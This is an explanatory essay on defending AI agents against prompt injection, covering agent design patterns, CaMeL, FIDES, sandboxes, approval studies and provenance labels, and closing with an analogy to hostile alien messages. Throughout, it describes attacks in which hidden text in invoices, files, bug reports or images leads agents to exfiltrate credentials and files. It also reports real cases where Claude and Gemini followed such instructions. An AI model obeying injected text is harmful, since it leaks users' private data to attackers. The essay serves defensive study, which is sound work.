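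An agent should choose its permissions before reading any text that an attacker could use to influence that choice. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current kinds of language model, so *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* builds on this idea with six patterns for agents with narrower jobs. In each pattern, once a model has read untrusted text, the surrounding software prevents that text from triggering a harmful action.

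The most restrictive pattern is an action selector. The model turns the user's request into one of a few prepared actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order. It never reads the result, so a hostile document there can't affect it. Customers can ask in ordinary language, but they are limited to the prepared actions.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls after reading only the user's request. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An attacker who controls a calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but can still change the email's contents.

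This would stop the theft in the invoice example. The manager asked which bills were due, so the plan would include reading the mail but not searching files or sending messages. But if the manager asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, the plan has to include a search and a reply, and the sender's text legitimately affects both. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hidden instruction could make the assistant search for extra information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The attacker doesn't need to change the recipient, because the reply already goes to the attacker.

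An agent with a fixed plan cannot change course when it learns something. An agent that answers questions from a database could run its query, but the model could not look at the results and decide to run another. Writing the plan as a computer program allows more complicated jobs. Labels attached to data as it moves through the program can also be used to enforce rules about where each piece may go, as in a system called CaMeL.

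### A reader without tools

Another pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes requests between them and stores the quarantined model's answers under names that the privileged model can use without receiving the answers themselves.

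If the manager asks the assistant to confirm receipt of the latest invoice, the job could go like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the supplier's email address.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns an address.
3. The software stores the address as `$ADDRESS` and gives only that name to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model requests a short confirmation to `$ADDRESS`.
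5. The software puts in the real address and sends the message.

The privileged model never reads the hidden lines in the invoice, so they cannot make it attach the customer list. They can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, which would send the email to a stranger. This does little harm if the email only confirms that the invoice arrived, but much more if it contains a confidential report.

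Limiting what the quarantined model can return adds further protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. It gives each file to a separate reader, which may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the file is an invoice. The software can enforce this by setting the probability of every other token to zero. With only two possible answers, the reader passes on at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit per file, whatever the file contains, while looser formats let more through.

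| What the reader may return | Most it can pass per document |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 3 bits |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 10 bits |
| A 30-character name made of lower-case letters, digits and underscores | 156 bits |
| 100 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 1,661 bits |

The 30-character name comes from their example of a programming agent that sees outside documentation only as a formal list of functions. They think a sufficiently strict version of that format would probably block an injection. But `delete_all_files_before_tests` has only 29 characters, so a length limit alone would let a short instruction through.

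The one-bit limit holds only if nothing else about the reader affects what happens next. If the software treats a crash differently from "yes" and "no", there are three possible results and the file can pass almost 1.6 bits. Counting a crash as "no" removes the extra result. Each additional question also lets the file pass up to one more bit. An agent that could keep asking about the same file, basing each question on the last answer, could get any ten-digit account number from it in 34 answers.

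A reader that can only answer "yes" or "no" can still give a false answer. An attacker can write a file that isn't an invoice but makes the reader say it is, and the software will send it to the accounts department. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the attacker could also get a file there by submitting a real invoice, so the false answer gives the file no more control than the designer intended. The danger may return if someone in accounts gives the file to another assistant that reads it without these limits.

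Separate readers also keep one document from affecting another. If each CV in the NCSC's recruiting example had its own reader, a dishonest candidate could still raise their own score but could not tell the model to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. The protection weakens if the recruiter then wants a written comparison of the best candidates, because one model has to read several CVs together. An attacker can match a CV closely to the public job advertisement so that it is included in this comparison.

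### Sandboxes for programming agents

A programming agent has to read error messages, try different commands and run programs it has just written, so its developer can rarely plan its steps in advance or list every useful action. Developers usually run the agent in a sandbox that limits which files and servers it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a sandbox for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The computer's operating system enforces the limits, so they also cover any program the agent starts.

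The sandbox needs limits on both files and network access. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could read a secret key and send it away. Without file limits, it could change files outside its workspace and use them to escape the sandbox and its network limits. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files and write inside its workspace, but it needs the user's permission for any network connection. It can do most of its work without stopping to ask, and Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

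A rule that covers only one tool is much weaker. Google's programming tool Antigravity refused to open protected files directly. In November 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that an injection could lead its model, Gemini, to work around the rule by reading the files with a general command-line tool. The model then sent the contents out through a website on Antigravity's default list of permitted sites, one that lets anyone create a page and see the requests it receives.

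In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so defences that look for a conflict with the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would reliably stop such an attack.

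A month earlier, PromptArmor had found a way to get files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, despite its sandbox. Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which had access only to the folders the user had chosen. It could connect only to approved servers, including Anthropic's. PromptArmor hid instructions in a file, along with a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's server, which was on the approved list.

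The sandbox worked as specified, but the specification allowed too much. Cowork needed to contact Anthropic's server only on behalf of its user, but the list of approved addresses let it do so on behalf of anyone. Anthropic now rejects requests that do not carry the session's own credential, and advises developers to treat each approved address as permission to use every function available there. If an attacker takes over an approved service, the list can also give them a route through the sandbox's boundary, as InfoQ (2026) points out about a sandbox at the software company GitLab.

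A sandbox can also fail because of timing. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that worked before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted a project folder. In the simplest attack, Claude Code read a settings file from the folder at startup and ran a command the attacker had put in the file. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before processing such files.

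In Anthropic's experience, well-tested components such as the virtual machine held up, while the parts it had written itself failed. Isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent inside the virtual machine. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that focusing on a mechanism that is logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it means showing that the designers have anticipated every threat.

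### Asking a person first

When an agent needs all three properties in Meta's rule, a person's approval is supposed to replace the missing limit. That works only if the person reads what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless.

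An experiment in the August article gives more direct evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

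Anthropic commissioned the study before making an automated check the default. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and people may be more careful with their own files. Some of the decline during a session may also have occurred because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests, so they made up more of the group later on. Still, the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and real attackers try to make theirs look routine.

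The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. In this experiment, a person clicking through requests added almost nothing to the automated check.

Approval may work better when people have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections must concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but people seem to read the plans. The form of the request matters too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a draft email is fairly easy to review on a computer and much harder through a voice assistant, and that even a careful reader cannot see information hidden in invisible characters.

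The automated check is part of auto mode, which Anthropic also used in its browser tests. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not web pages or the agent's explanations. An attacker's text therefore cannot reach it directly, and a hijacked agent's explanations cannot influence its decisions. In an earlier test, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

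Trajectory Labs, an outside company, found that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time in the same evaluation, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but doubts that it can stop every attack. For example, a software package's instructions might tell an agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests. Because this is a normal step in programming, auto mode's check has no obvious way to detect that the helper steals data. A sandbox without network access would stop the theft even if the check approved the command. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

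### Wrong answers and necessary actions

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT's personal accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract private data through an injection. OpenAI warns that hostile text in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer inaccurate. Every sandbox has this weakness. If the email assistant can only read mail and talk to the manager, a hidden line in an invoice can still make it report the wrong bank account for a genuine supplier. The manager may then pay the thief.

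A useful assistant has to affect something, even if only what its user believes, so preventing all outward effects would mean switching it off. Many people also want theirs to send email or pay bills. Limits can still reduce the harm from mistakes. For example, a company might let its assistant pay a total of up to $500 a week to 20 suppliers whose account details the company has already confirmed. An attacker who took over the assistant could then misdirect at most $500 a week, and only to those suppliers.

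This arrangement does not work for a new supplier, because somebody first has to add its account number to the list. The number might come from a signed contract, from the manager or from an email that anyone could have sent. The assistant's permissions determine whether it may use the number, but they do not record where the number came from.

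## Tracking where information came from

A payment assistant can refuse an account number from a stranger's email only if its software has kept a record of where the number came from. Provenance is a record of this kind. It covers the source of a piece of information and what has happened to it since. Companies often want their software to act only on information from a "trusted source", but that phrase runs together four questions:

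- Who sent this?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- Is it true?
- May it direct what the reader does?

Computers can often settle the first two. Mail servers can use a standard called DMARC to check that a message came from the domain in the sender's address. A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Neither method shows whether the contents are true or whether the sender has any right to give orders.

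| Message | Known sender? | Unaltered? | True? | May direct the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed signal from another star | Only a direction in the sky | Yes, since the recording | Unknown | No |
| Colleague's email quoting a stranger | Yes, for the email itself | Yes | Unknown | Only the colleague's own requests |
| Page on a hacked website | Yes, the site's server | Not since its owner wrote it | Doubtful | No |
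| Stranger's correct note that a bill is overdue | No | Unknown | Yes | No |

Verifying where a message came from doesn't show that it is safe. Several observatories can agree on the source of an alien signal without knowing the sender's intentions. A colleague's email can pass every check on its sender while quoting a customer's message that contains a hidden instruction. A hacked website still has its genuine certificate, so a browser will accept the attacker's page as the site's own. Being right is also separate from having authority. A stranger can be right that a bill is overdue without being able to order anyone to pay it, and a manager can order a payment even when mistaken about the amount.

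### Labels that follow the data

An integrity label is a tag on data that records how far its source may influence actions. It answers the fourth question, usually based on answers to the first two, but not the third.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 model sorts programs and data into levels of integrity. Under its strict rules, a program cannot change data above its level or read data below it. An email assistant that followed these rules could never open a stranger's message. A looser version lets a program read low-integrity data but then lowers the program's level. Defences for AI agents mostly work this way.

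The rule for combining data comes from a paper of 1976. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, assigns every piece of data to a class and derives the class of any result from the classes of its inputs, whatever the calculation was. For integrity, the result gets the lowest label among its inputs:

ℓ(result) = min(ℓ(*x*₁), …, ℓ(*x*ₙ))

An action *a* then runs only if

ℓ(*a*) ≥ *τ*(*a*)

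where ℓ(*a*) is the lowest label among the things that influenced the request for the action, and *τ*(*a*) is the threshold that someone has set for it. (Many papers put trusted data at the bottom of the scale and take the maximum, which comes to the same thing.)

Suppose the manager's words have label 2, colleagues' documents have label 1 and everything else has label 0. A summary that combines a colleague's report with a web page gets label 0, the lower of their two labels. The assistant may show the summary to the manager if that action has a threshold of 0, but the summary can't trigger a payment with a threshold of 2. Translating or rewriting the summary can't raise its label, because no calculation can. Only a decision outside the rule can raise it, for example when the manager phones a supplier to confirm an account number.

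Labels can protect secrets too. Here the label is a list of people who may read the data, and a result goes only to people on the lists of all its inputs. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. A reply based on both emails has the label

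{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the software will not send it to Marco on its own. Nobody has attacked anything in this example, and the label still prevents a leak.

Information can also move without anyone copying it. Denning describes a program that sets *b* to 0 only if *a* is 0. If *b* started at 1, anyone who sees its final value learns whether *a* was 0, even if the program never changed *b*. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Agents produce implicit flows whenever private data affects which tool they use next, and these flows are hard to stop without also stopping useful work.

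### CaMeL and the contract

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", applies these ideas to AI agents. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025 as a Google DeepMind project. It fixes a flaw in Willison's design, which uses a privileged model and a quarantined one. In that design, hostile text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong email address. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the criticism and calls CaMeL the first credible defence that does not simply add more AI.

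In CaMeL, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts particular facts from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

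When the manager asks which bills are due this week, the program only has to fetch the mail, have the reading model list the bills, and display the list. The white lines in the attacker's invoice reach only the reading model. They can't start a search for the customer list because the program has no search step.

A request that sends something out needs the tags. Suppose the manager writes, "Send the signed contract to the supplier who invoiced us today. Their address is on the invoice." The planning model might produce this:

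```
invoice  = latest_email("invoice")
address  = ask_reader("Supplier's email address?", invoice)
contract = find_file("signed contract")
send_email(to=address, attach=contract)
```

With a hostile invoice, the run would go as follows:

1. The planning model writes the program before any model has read the invoice.
2. The interpreter fetches the invoice and tags it as an outside email.
3. The white lines make the reading model return the thief's address. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the invoice.
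4. The interpreter fetches the contract. Its tags show that it came from the company's files and that only the manager, the legal department and the real supplier may read it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter runs the policy for email. This one requires a recipient that the manager typed or that appears in the company's address book. The thief's address is neither, so the software stops and asks the manager.

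If the white lines had named a different supplier in the address book, this policy would have let the email through. A second policy could compare the recipient with the contract's permitted readers and block the email. Both policies work without anyone recognising the invoice as an attack. But the first would also block email to an honest supplier whose address is new to the company, because that address would come from the same source as the thief's.

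The design can also help protect privacy. The company that runs the planning model receives only the user's request, so a small reading model on the user's own computer could handle all the private mail.

### What CaMeL costs and what it lets through

AgentDojo is a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks planted in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites CaMeL's early result of 67% of tasks completed. Debenedetti and colleagues' revised paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL therefore lowers task completion by about seven percentage points, and running a second model adds time and money. Someone also has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, doubts that ordinary users can manage this.

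The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and with what data. As with a sandbox, a hostile email can still make the answer wrong, for example by causing the reading model to leave a bill off the list. Tallam and Miller add that a summary may repeat a line such as "forward this file to finance", and a person may obey it. They also note that CaMeL treats the user's first message as safe, although the user may have pasted in an attacker's prompt. An Anthropic employee did this in the company's internal exercise.

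Tracking can also miss implicit flows, in which a program's behavior reveals a secret without copying it. If a program fetches a harmless web page once for each unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the requests in the access log. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit per run. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting loops and handling errors uniformly. Their paper is a proposal from a security company and reports little testing of these remedies.

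Planning everything in advance is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. Their average plan contained about 40 branches and 41 tool calls, compared with about four branches and five tool calls for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but they could choose among the steps already there. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, and the agent clicked on it because the plan told it to dismiss such banners. Policies can state who may receive an email, but they give little protection here because the meaning of a click depends entirely on what is under the pointer.

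CaMeL detects a forbidden step only when it reaches it, perhaps after a long and expensive run. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension converts the program into a map of its possible states and checks the whole map before anything runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a plan fails the check, the checker produces an example of the failure, which the planning model uses to write a better plan. The map includes some paths that the program would never take, so the checker may reject a safe plan.

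### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a related system from Microsoft researchers called FIDES, the Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns data with a lower label than the current context, the software gives the model a name such as `#read_emails_0` in place of the data, as in Willison's design.

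FIDES labels the decision to use a tool separately from each detail of the request. A policy can therefore require the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient to come from trusted sources, while allowing the message itself to quote a web page.

In some tasks, the agent's next step depends on what untrusted text contains. For example, a user may ask for a calendar entry if any of three emails proposes a meeting. The planning model can get a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model, and a policy may allow that one bit of influence from untrusted text. The planning model can also read the hidden text in full, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policies block consequential actions for the rest of the run. CaMeL's planning model does not have this second option.

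In AgentDojo's security tests, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, because the planning model sometimes read the hostile text. With the checks on, no attack achieved a goal that the policies prohibited. These were fixed attacks, which normally prove little about a defence. But the checks do not depend on how persuasive a text is, so a cleverer attacker would have to find a wrong label or a badly written policy.

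The table gives the share of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent's score fell from 84% to 42% once the checks applied, while FIDES scored 50%. With o1, which is stronger at reasoning, FIDES led the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points. FIDES had larger losses than CaMeL, but the two teams used different models and policies, so this does not show that FIDES is the worse design. Costa and colleagues also labelled data strictly, treating the body of every email as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used an email body.

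Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the policy prohibits. One task succeeded when it should have failed. The agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction, and it judged the transactions by their amounts, which had trusted labels, without reading the untrusted descriptions.

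FIDES's guarantee of secrecy covers only direct flows, so an outsider who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still learn something from it. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid nearly all outside communication after the agent had read anything private. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that such leaks can be made efficient. If private data determines which of 1,000 public pages an agent opens, each visit reveals about 10 bits, and six visits are enough to leak a 16-digit card number.

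### Paraphrases, mixtures and label creep

Copied text is easy to trace, but language models rarely reproduce their sources word for word. When a model reads ten emails and writes two sentences, no one can reliably tell which email contributed what. A filter that compares the output with the originals will miss a paraphrase. Systems like FIDES therefore label the output according to everything in the model's context, regardless of wording. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses this kind of tracking to protect private records. Before the system sends a message, a checker receives every record that might have influenced it, so it can look for quotations, disguised references and omissions that reveal private information.

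The label exists only in the software around the model. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a new document, or an agent saves it in a memory that stores no labels, the text loses the record of where it came from. The bookkeeping agent's false note about a supplier's new bank account would do less harm if it still carried the low-trust label of the web page it came from.

Cautious labeling can make the labels useless, because a single untrusted input makes an agent's whole context untrusted. If one search result in 20 is untrusted and the agent reads *n* results, the chance that its context is still trusted is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% after 20 results and 8% after 50. Eventually everything has the lowest label. Military computing had a similar problem with secrecy labels, which rose instead of falling. Under a 1969 rule known as the high-water mark, someone who looked up a word in an unclassified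 dictionary while writing a secret report would turn the dictionary into a secret document.

As an alternative to hiding untrusted text behind names, Costa and colleagues mention software that estimates which messages influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can have a higher trust label because the model generated it without the other messages. The discarded text may still have affected which messages the software kept, so it can still have a small influence on the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that measure how much information an output carries from each source, so that an output slightly influenced by an untrusted email need not be treated the same as one that copies the email in full. It also notes that it is hard to decide which parts of a model's context should have separate labels.

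*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a system built on FIDES. PRUDENTIA tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid reading untrusted text needlessly. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which raises the text's label. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

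They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based defenses, because the defended agents had to finish without help while ordinary agents could take any action without a person checking it. In their tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA finished slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

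These results assume that people decide correctly when asked, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands did not. A wrong endorsement is worse than a wrong approval because the endorsement covers everything in the text. If the manager endorsed the invoice without noticing the white lines, the assistant could treat those lines as trusted.

### Labels in working products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, an experimental labeling feature in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In the example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A public report contains a hidden request to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but its context is then labeled private, and the policy for public comments blocks the post.

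The toolkit treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, so a programmer who forgets one label can create a security hole without warning. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default would reverse this choice, and Microsoft has asked developers whether to make that change. Microsoft also warns that one untrusted report makes the rest of a run untrusted unless the developer removes the report from the context.

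GitHub's server for agents can now also label content from public repositories, or project folders, as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This is a sensible first guess, but a private repository may contain a customer's complaint that an employee pasted in, and the label would then mark that outsider's text as trusted.

GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a stricter system for automated jobs, which ranks each item by who wrote it and what review it has had. Code that a maintainer has merged into the main project ranks highest, followed by content from members, outside contributors, and then newcomers with no history. The project sets a minimum rank, and the software removes anything below it before the model reads the rest. A maintainer can promote a stranger's comment with a thumbs-up, but another maintainer can override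 that with a thumbs-down.

This filter does not yet prevent leaks between repositories, and if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter treats the attacker's comments as approved. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a demonstration of such a leak, called GitLost, which the security company Noma disclosed in July 2026. A public bug report steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. Setting the filter's minimum high would have kept the report from the agent, but an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports has to read them.

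### Datasets, tools and pictures

For training data, the simplest record is a hash, which shows whether a file has changed since the publisher listed it, but not whether the file was originally harmless. Checking hashes also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website recompresses a picture. A dated snapshot preserves any bad edit that nobody had noticed when it was taken. Signing sources doesn't stop someone from publishing 250 poisoned pages on their own site, since they can truthfully sign them as their own.

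Source records are more useful after someone discovers an attack, because the developer can then find everything else from the same site and retrain without it. If another model generated the data, a record of which model may reveal a risk that the developer would miss by reading the examples.

The finished model contains no such record, because training blends all the documents into one set of weights. If the lowest-label rule applied to training, any model trained on the open web would have the lowest label, and so would everything it wrote. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this conclusion by assuming that the planning model is trustworthy, which would be false if the model had a backdoor. CaMeL keeps strangers' text away from the planning model, but the user's own request could contain the backdoor's trigger, such as a company's name.

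Tools need provenance because a model reads a description of each tool before using it, and an attacker can hide instructions there. Kolluri and colleagues treat these descriptions as trusted and leave such attacks out of scope. A developer can have the publisher sign the description and the program, record the approved version, and refuse any later version until someone has reviewed it. This prevents the approved version from being replaced unnoticed, but a tool that runs on somebody else's server can change its behaviour while its description stays the same. Signatures also don't protect against a dishonest publisher. In 2024, programmers discovered that a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, had put a backdoor into two official releases.

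For pictures, video and sound, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has developed a standard for "content credentials". A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, and a hash ties the record to the contents. A screenshot does not include the record, and some websites strip it from uploads, so a missing record proves nothing about a picture. A valid record does not prove that the scene was real, because a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen that shows a fake. An authentic photograph can also carry an attack on an AI agent that reads the text in pictures, for example if it shows a poster with instructions for assistants to forward their users' mail.

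## Where the comparison between alien signals and AI inputs fails

Provenance has the same limits for an email as for a signal from another star. Similarities like this suggest an argument by analogy:

1. Astronomers and AI agents both process messages from senders they do not know.
2. In both cases, processing a message can give it control over the reader.
3. The same precautions therefore suit both.

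The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because whether a precaution works also depends on how much the sender knows about the reader, how often it can try and how much harm a failure would do. The premises themselves are reasonable, since injected text has taken control of AI agents in many tests, and an alien program could gain control of something if people ran it.

### Who has drawn the comparison

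Scientists have discussed aliens and AI together for more than fifty years. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes an afternoon at the first US–Soviet SETI conference, in 1971, when the topic was whether AI would revolutionise the world or destroy it.

Others have borrowed the language of computer security. A commenter on Barnett's argument for SETI risk called passive SETI an attack surface that accepts "unsanitized input from literally anyone, anywhere in the universe". Unsanitised input, which nobody has checked or cleaned, makes SQL injection possible. Another commenter, under Schneier's 2018 post on malware from space, joked that aliens would hide web attacks in their messages and concluded, "Never trust user input".

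In the AI safety paper *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) collects impossibility results from many fields to argue that nobody can fully control advanced AI. For astronomy, he quotes Hippke and Learned's claim about decontamination. He also considers the reply that developers design their AI and so do not face an arbitrary one "as if gifted to us by aliens". He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who puts the chance of controlling a superintelligent entity from outer space at roughly zero but thinks people who build their own machines have an easier task.

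Yampolskiy doubts that this difference will help much in practice. He estimates that 1% of AI researchers work on safety and generously supposes that each is ten times as productive as the others. The chance that one of them builds the first general AI is then

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 9%

He treats the remaining 91% as the chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI. This overstates how much human-built AI resembles an alien program. Even developers who do not specialise in safety choose their model's training data, test the model before release and can retrain it. The recipients of an alien program could only test it, at their own risk.

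*What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common*, a doctoral student's essay from the University of Oxford, links SETI to AI safety in another way, through "self-modifying communication", in which messages change the rules for interpreting later messages. Astronomers who assumed fixed rules might mistake such a signal for noise. Similarly, auditors might struggle to check an AI system that gradually changed how its users understood it.

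None of these comparisons is about prompt injection, and no published work seems to compare prompt injection with alien messages in any detail. The comparison in the following table is therefore new, and critics have not yet tested it. The fourth column gives a precaution that suits both kinds of reader, and the last column gives one that suits only the kind named in brackets.

| Feature | Alien message | Text an AI agent reads | Suits both | Suits only one |
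|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's knowledge of the reader | Very little | Often has the same model | Isolating the reader | Relying on the sender's ignorance (astronomers) |
| Feedback | Years per reply, if any | Seconds per attempt | Limiting what the reader can contact | Blocking a sender after failed attempts (agents) |
| Shared language | None at first | Yes | Accepting only strict formats | Training a detector on known attacks (agents) |
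| Frequency of hostile messages | Unknown | Low, and partly measured | Limits that work at any frequency | Setting a detector's threshold (agents) |
| Sender's ability | Perhaps far above the reader's | Usually comparable | Limits that simple software enforces | Having an AI approve the content (agents) |
| Worst outcome | Human extinction, in Turchin's scenario | Usually lost money or data | Least privilege | Accepting a small failure rate (agents) |
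| Reversibility | One mistake may be final | Often repairable | Keeping the original data and a log | Patching after a failure (agents) |
| Refusing to read | Possible, but others may read it | Usually means giving up the task | Reading only what the task needs | Waiting for years (astronomers) |

### What the sender knows and can try

Leech's calculation depends on the sender's ignorance of human computers, which protects astronomers better than any filter could. Another commenter on Schneier's post asked how aliens could test their malware without an Intel processor. Someone on Earth who wants to hijack an email assistant can write in a language the model learned in training. They can often also download the same model, or pay to use it, and test attacks on it privately.

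Rehearsal helps so much because it lets an attacker solve a problem one piece at a time. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker makes ten correct choices, each from 100 options. Without feedback, the attacker has to search 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations, but an attacker who can tell after each attempt whether the latest choice was right needs at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 attempts. Real feedback from a language model is less clear, but automated attacks exploit the same advantage. A sender at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for each answer, so 1,000 attempts would take over 8,000 years, even if people on Earth reported every result.

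This difference would also help investigators identify the sender. As a commenter on Centauri Dreams pointed out, a signal that worked as a computer virus would probably not be extraterrestrial. Leech gives a blind alien attempt a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of even reaching its own code. If one human forgery in 1,000 contains a working exploit, such an exploit is at least 10¹⁴ times as likely in a forgery as in an alien message. Astronomers who had put the odds at a million to one in favour of aliens should, after finding a working exploit, put them at 100 million to one in favour of a human forger.

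An alien sender's ignorance protects people only until someone runs the program it sent. McConnell notes that such a program could interact with its users in real time, without the delay of signals travelling between stars. He means this as an advantage for communication, but a hostile program could also quickly try one approach after another on the people and computers around it. Isolating the program is therefore as important as isolating an agent that reads strangers' email.

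Turchin also thinks the sender might have practised on other civilisations. If civilisations lie about 100 million light-years apart and the first appeared 5 billion years ago, a self-copying message could have gone through 50 rounds of copying, with the most effective versions spreading furthest. That is few compared with prompt injection, where an automated attacker can make 200 attempts on one task, though each round of copying could involve many civilisations. The sender would also learn only what those civilisations had in common. They might all understand pictures and feel curious, but they would not all use Intel processors, so the practice would improve the bait much more than it would improve an exploit.

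Having no shared language makes an alien attack both harder to carry out and easier to notice. In Turchin's scenario, the sender has to explain its computer before anyone can run its program, and he says scientists would recognise the possibility of an attack by then. People would still have to decide whether to run the program. With an AI assistant, an attacker can hide one English sentence among hundreds of others in an invoice. The assistant may act on that sentence before anyone knows it is there, and its users may never find out.

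### How often strangers' messages are hostile

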